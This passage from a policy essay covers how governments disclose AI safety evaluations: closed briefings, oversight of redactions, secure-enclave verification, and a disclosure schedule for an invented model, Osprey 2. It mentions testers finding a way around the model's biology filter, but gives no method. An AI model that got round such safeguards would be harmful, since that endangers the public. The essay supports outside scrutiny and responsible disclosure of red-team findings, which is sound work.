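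The case against closed briefings is convincing for policy debates, which contain few secrets. It is weaker for a finding such as an unfixed way around a biology filter, because without a closed briefing legislators would probably hear nothing. A closed session does the most damage when it replaces a public one. A committee could reduce that risk by announcing each briefing, naming the model, and publishing a short statement of its conclusions.

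Britain's parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee already works roughly like this. It hears secret evidence and publishes reports on the intelligence agencies. The prime minister can have passages removed if they would harm the agencies' work, but the committee must state in the report that material was removed. Parliament would probably have to extend the committee's remit for the committee to examine AISI's tests regularly.

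### Who checks the redactions

A developer that removes a passage from a report may be protecting a trade secret or hiding a bad result, and readers can't tell which. Charnock and colleagues would give developers only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep control of the text and tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. This wouldn't harm a developer that had removed only technical details.

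The safeguard works less well for government tests, because the government may be the one that wants the passage removed. AISI could credibly tell readers that a company's redaction had left its conclusion intact, but CAISI could hardly do the same if the White House had ordered the cut, since the White House could also order it to leave out that assurance. An outside reviewer with security clearance would be more credible. The Federation of American Scientists has suggested that cleared research centres check the NSA's evaluations, and the same centres could compare a redacted report with the original. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which the Federation published in September, also proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Neither proposal is specifically about redactions. At present, the main outside checks are judges, tribunals and the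 Information Commissioner, who act only after someone has challenged a refusal.

A reviewer may be able to do some checks without reading the secrets. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. They put a model and a set of biology questions in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its operator can't read. The enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved. The test took less than two hours.

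A government could use a similar set-up to prove that a published score came from a particular model and set of questions without releasing the model or the questions. But the trial used public questions and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and running the largest models this way would be much harder. The certificate also can't show whether the questions were any good.

### A schedule for one model

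The table applies these ideas to Osprey 2, an invented model. Government testers had it for three weeks before release. They ran a simulated cyber attack, asked private biology questions and found a way around one of the model's filters, which the developer repaired before launch. The access agreement lets the government publish after the developer has checked the draft for errors and secrets.

The 90-day column uses Project Zero's deadline with one change. If the filter still had the flaw after 90 days, the government would publish that fact but keep the method secret, because customers can't repair the filter themselves.

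| Item | Release day | 90 days later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test took place | Yes, so that nobody mistakes silence for the lack of a test | Any tests since release, because the model may have changed | Nothing, because the launch is no longer a secret |
| Model and version | Osprey 2 and the exact version tested, because a score applies only to that version | Whether the version on sale is still the same, because customers use that one | Internal code names, which could reveal other products and don't help customers |
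| Terms of access | Dates and which safeguards were on, because readers need them to interpret the scores | Any access the developer refused, once it has had time to give its reasons | Details of the developer's internal tools, which can remain trade secrets for years |
| Method | Types of test and number of attempts, so that readers can judge the uncertainty | A description of the simulated network, once the testers have a replacement | The biology questions, which could help a weapon-maker and would spoil later tests |
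| Results | Main cyber and safeguard scores, and a one-sentence conclusion on biology, because customers and operators need a warning | Full cyber results with any corrections, because the testers have had time to check them | Transcripts of dangerous biology answers, because no later repair makes them harmless |
| What followed | That the developer repaired a filter, because customers should know the safeguards needed it | The general type of attack and whether the repair held, because a retest has reduced the risk | The filter's inner workings, which would help both attackers and rivals |
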